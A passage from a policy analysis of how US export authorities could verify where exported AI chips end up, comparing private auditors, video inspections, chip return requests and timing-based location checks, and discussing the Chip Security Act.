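### Private auditors

Grunewald would require the importers of certain goods to hire an export auditor. BIS could make this a condition of a license, or waive the license for sales that come with an approved auditor. Large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, manufacturers and new specialist firms could all apply to BIS for accreditation. The auditor would write an audit plan for BIS to approve, carry out the inspections, and report any sign of a violation.

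BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the program and 6 to 14 people to run it, although Grunewald describes these figures as highly uncertain. BIS already does similar work for its validated end users. But at the 840 visits a year that Grunewald recommends for every million chips, a team of 14 would receive 60 reports per person each year. With ten million chips, each person would receive 600, more than two every working day. BIS has been slow to act even on its own officers' reports, so it would need a better way to pick out the important ones.

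The larger problem is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. A company diverting chips wants an auditor who won't notice, and even an honest company may prefer one who is quick and cheap. BIS could penalize an auditor for failing to carry out the approved plan, but an auditor can follow every step without checking carefully. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

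Evidence from pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

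A European case shows why the content of the audit plan matters too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The court held that European rules imposed no general duty to do either. If BIS approved a plan for announced visits and label checks, an auditor could follow every step and still miss a large number of replicas.

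BIS could adopt the Gujarat arrangement by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a fund that all importers contribute to, and having its own officers repeat some inspections. If an auditor wrongly passes 10 of 100 sites and BIS reinspects five of the 100 at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten. That is a serious risk for an auditor whose whole business depends on accreditation. Repeating 5% of 840 visits would take 42 trips a year, which even the present staff could manage. The officers would have to visit soon after the auditor, before the company could blame a discrepancy on something that happened in between.

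Grunewald expects competition among auditors to make inspections cheaper, but random assignment would reduce that competition because importers could no longer choose their auditor. BIS could keep some of it by having firms bid for a place on the list from which it assigns auditors.

### Video from the data center

Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of video check. In the first, fixed cameras monitor the servers. Nuclear inspectors have long used this method. The IAEA keeps cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. In the second, a data center staff member carries a camera through the building and follows an auditor's instructions over a live connection.

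The main threat to both is false footage. A company could play an old recording, or use AI to generate a convincing picture of a full data center while the auditor watches. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several safeguards:

- The camera stores a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so the auditor can confirm which device the footage came from.
- It adds a signed time and location to the footage and sends everything over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls.
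- Each fixed camera is in view of another, so that anyone who covers or moves one appears on the other.
- Laser scanners mark out a boundary around the equipment and detect movement across it. A cheat would have to fool the scanners as well as the cameras.
- During a walkthrough, the auditor makes requests that the staff can't predict, such as holding up a code, going to a particular rack or opening a server.

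The IAEA's cameras aren't on sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable certificates but couldn't confirm that it records a location. A recorded location is also weak evidence if it comes from the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS signals can be faked with equipment that costs about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

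Even genuine footage from a certified camera can mislead an auditor if the racks contain replicas. A walkthrough can reveal them if the auditor has the staff open or start some servers, but the staff handle the equipment and can choose what to show the camera. An officer in the room can notice that a server is too light or gives off no heat.

A video walkthrough saves airfare, but most of the inspection work remains. At ten minutes per server, examining 58 servers takes about ten hours, whether on video or in person.

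Fixed cameras are more useful because they cover the time between visits. Suppose an officer identifies all 800 GPUs at the Malaysian data center by attestation, and cameras then record the racks and doors. If the company removed 30 servers in March and returned them for an inspection in December, a reviewer could see it in the footage. The cameras would also record ordinary repairs, but a site this size replaces only three or four GPUs a year. Even with repairs to fans and network cards, a reviewer could check each opened server against the maintenance log. The method works only if the officer's first inspection was sound.

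### Calling in a single chip

Under a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a chip registry and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring an established courier such as DHL or FedEx, whose records show where the parcel was sent from. Staff would check the chip and return it. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation.

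The deadline is short so that a chip in China is unlikely to arrive in time. The smuggler would have to find the buyer who has that particular chip, persuade the buyer to take it out of a working machine, and get it across a border. But a single GPU fits in a suitcase, and the flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. The courier's records help detect this, because a parcel posted beside the airport is suspicious when the data center is 300 kilometers away.

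The burden on the owner is modest. CNAS's plan for such requests calls for one chip in every 2,000 each year, while data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 because of faults. The Malaysian company would get a request about once every two and a half years. It would have to shut down a server to remove the GPU, but BIS could lend it a replacement from a reserve stock so the server didn't sit idle. Customers' data would be safe, since a GPU's memory loses its contents without power. The burden would be greater with Nvidia's NVL72 racks, because their GPUs share circuit boards with other processors and the owner would have to send a whole board.

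Each post would need secure storage and staff who can recognize replicas and swapped identifiers. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. With a suitable test bench, the staff could also power up a chip and identify it by attestation. This would be stronger evidence than the same test in a data center, because a chip in their hands couldn't pass the challenge to another chip elsewhere.

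Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a location check should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that mail-in and video inspections both fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate mail-in inspections as highly effective and video as moderately effective. The disagreement over mail-in inspections probably depends on how the chip is checked when it arrives. If a clerk only reads a label, Feldgoise is right, but testing the chip's secret key would remove most of the risk of substitution.

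Return requests are also a weak defense against small-scale smuggling. If requests cover one chip in 2,000 each year, someone who has diverted 200 chips has about a 10% chance of being asked to return any of them that year.

### How timing limits distance

Delay-based location verification adds timing to attestation. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The landmark's operator then uses that time to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark.

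Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. The message has to go out and come back, so if *v* is the speed and *t* the total time, the distance *d* satisfies

*d ≤ v × t / 2*

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals have traveled at most 2,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It will normally be much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

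Suppose the Malaysian data center is in Johor, just across the water from a landmark in Singapore, and a chip there responds in 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 kilometers of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the operator can rule out China without knowing which building the chip is in.

The same reply would prove much less in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. A landmark there could rule out that the chip is in China only if the chip replied within about 1.3 milliseconds. Every millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature adds 100 kilometers to the bound on its distance from the landmark. Designers can reduce this delay by having the chip prepare in advance, leaving only a very fast calculation for the timed part.

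With several landmarks, the chip has to be inside all of their circles, which narrows the area. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. CSET says the best case is about 20 miles (32 kilometers), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). GPS is far more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often don't reach the inside of a data center.

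A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because anyone can delay a message. The system therefore produces a list of chips whose owners haven't shown that the chips are outside China, but it will almost never prove that a chip is in China.

### From the H100 prototype to Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary version of this system for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since developed its own version, which estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. It is part of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia initially offered as an option.

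On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool a requirement for newer cloud companies outside the United States (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), but it hasn't given a start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which shows that the method works outside the laboratory, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, since a missing chip may belong to one of its largest customers. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS run the landmarks. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, each reseller could say the chip was now someone else's responsibility.

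Published estimates of the cost differ, but all are low. IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar figure for developing the chips' built-in software alone, and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. IAPS may have assumed a smaller network. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and a network that only had to rule out China would need fewer. With 500 landmarks, Avellar and Grunewald's annual estimate works out to $5,000 to $25,000 per landmark, a plausible price for renting and maintaining a server.

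For one million chips, Grunewald's site visits would cost about the same as the cheapest version of this network. For ten million chips, the visits would cost ten times as much, while the landmarks would cost little more. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared the methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages. But a failed timing check doesn't show what happened to the chip, so somebody still has to investigate.

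Each check takes so little effort that all 800 GPUs at the Malaysian site could respond to one every day, and the company couldn't hide a single missing GPU among the rest.

### When the chip can't answer, or someone cheats

Like attestation, timing shows nothing about chips that are in transit, in storage or switched off. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China straight after delivery, so a landmark would have had no earlier reply for comparison. A rule could require each chip to answer from its declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery, but BIS would not learn of such a diversion until the deadline passed, when the servers would already be in China.

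Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters finding that US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were bound for China. Such tracking helps only with shipments that somebody already suspects.

Relaying a landmark's message to a chip in another country doesn't help a cheat, because the longer journey makes the chip look farther away. To make a distant chip look near, the company has to exploit a weaker part of the system:

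- *The assumed speed.* Messages on the ordinary internet take about twice as long as they would in a straight fiber, and an operator who allows for this gets a tighter estimate. But a company with a private, direct line can then seem to be half as far away as it is. The strict bound avoids this problem, at the price of precision. An operator who is also worried about radio links, which are faster than fiber, should use 300 kilometers per millisecond. A 10-millisecond reply then allows 1,500 kilometers.
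- *The key.* A device with a stolen key could answer from Malaysia for a chip in China. Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, and extracting it would take highly specialized tools.
- *The landmark.* Someone who takes control of a landmark can report any time they like. With several landmarks under different management, an operator can look for results that don't fit together.

These attacks take skill or money, and some take both for every chip. A reseller with 200 GPUs probably couldn't carry them out, but a state-backed buyer of 10,000 could afford them more easily.

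### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. The act has since become part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the act and that Congress had not yet passed the bill but was on track to do so within days.

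Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Chips already installed abroad appear to be outside this requirement until someone transfers them.

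Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's definition lists about four mechanisms but requires only one, and that Commerce decides which. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for each visit. The criticism is fair, since Commerce could meet the wording with one announced count a year. The word "reliable" is the only obstacle to such a weak choice.

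CSET sees some value in leaving the method open at first. Companies could use any method that meets CSET's four criteria, and BIS could later require the one that performs best. By CSET's own assessment, however, only physical inspections and timed messages currently meet the criteria.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). But Nvidia now requires some of its customers to run tracking software, so the claim that tracking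 is infeasible is hard to defend.

### False alarms, back doors and lost customers

Honest companies will sometimes fail a location check. A server may be off for repair, a customer may keep its machines off the internet for security, or a network company may reroute traffic. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's reply time can mean either that someone moved the chip or that the connection changed.

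Repeating the check removes many of these alarms. Congestion can only slow a message down, so the operator can send many and keep the fastest reply. If only one message in five is fast enough to prove the chip's location, the chance that 20 in a row all fail is about 1%, assuming the delays are independent. Machines that are off or disconnected need something else, such as a deadline of several weeks or a video call. BIS would have to set that deadline carefully, because smugglers would also have those weeks before they had to respond.

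If a company deliberately delays its chips' replies, the area where the chips could be grows until it covers most of the world. An operator who sees this at one site while chips at neighboring sites reply normally has good reason to ask why.

Critics compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted communications. The comparison is weak if the system does only what its supporters describe, because the landmark receives a signature and a time but no information about the programs or data on the chip. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can check. Owners can refuse to answer, but if the law required an answer, refusing would prompt an investigation.

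The concern is stronger for later additions. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if it can't prove where it is. A foreign government might accept a system that reports a rough location but still refuse to depend on chips that an American agency, or a hacker who has broken into the landmarks, could turn off. The March text requires verifying diversion, which a system can do without being able to disable a chip. Keeping the two functions separate would make the system easier to trust, but a diverted chip would keep working.

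*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. China has already used the issue. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

Supporters reply that location checks could help American sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that without the checks BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, and approving exports that smugglers can divert. With the checks, the fund argues, BIS could approve more sales. That is plausible for a country like Malaysia, where the alternative since November has been a license requirement. But buyers would gain only if BIS relaxed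 its rules, and the March text as Rehman quotes it contains no promise that it will.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little on its own. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies would take the same time in both cases. This is correct, but a physical count doesn't show who is using the chips either, so BIS has to check customers separately with either method.

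### Using signals to choose the visits

Avellar and Grunewald propose combining the methods in layers. Timed messages would run continuously, video checks would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk buyers and sites where something looked wrong. CSET similarly recommends physical inspections to investigate the leads that timing produces.

An invented example shows how much the signals could help. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, 20 of them are diverting chips, and inspectors can make 100 visits a year. The signals flag 80% of the diverting sites and 5% of the honest ones, which is 16 diverting sites and 49 honest ones, or 65 in all. The last column of the table assumes that smugglers have learned to defeat the signals, so BIS sees flags only at the 49 honest sites.

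| How inspectors choose sites | Diverting sites visited if the signals work | If smugglers defeat the signals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2 | 2 |
| Only the flagged sites | 16 | 0 |
| The flagged sites, and the rest at random | 16 | 1 |

When the signals work, inspectors who follow them reach eight times as many diverting sites. But if BIS sent inspectors only to flagged sites, a smuggler who could defeat the signals would never be inspected. The random visits prevent this and also show how well the signals work. If inspectors keep finding diversion at unflagged sites, BIS knows that someone is defeating the signals.

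Cheaper checks that don't require an inspector's visit can free up visits for random checks. An auditor could ask a flagged site for its repair log and a video walkthrough, or have BIS call in two or three of the silent chips. If these checks explained 30 of the 49 false alarms, inspectors could make 30 more random visits. A company that diverted chips could also try to pass these checks with a false explanation, so some of the explained sites should stay in the random draw.

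This design would deal with several of the failures in the earlier cases. The company with sites in three countries couldn't lose 30 servers between its inventories without detection, because their 240 GPUs would stop responding. Replicas would never respond, and GPUs removed from cases left in the racks would stop responding. A company that took ten servers before each visit would no longer have months to sell them and tidy its records.

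Location signals would leave other gaps. A front company like Janford never declares the foreign site where its chips will run, so the system would show only that some chips sold in Florida had stopped responding. It would not cover older chips without the necessary software or servers in storage, where Nvidia says it found many of Megaspeed's. The 90 servers that the Chinese customer rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, as would the servers of an operator with a hidden owner.

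The flags would also add work for BIS agents and specialists who already struggle to follow up. If 65 sites a year produce flags that nobody investigates, a smuggler can evade the controls without defeating the signals.
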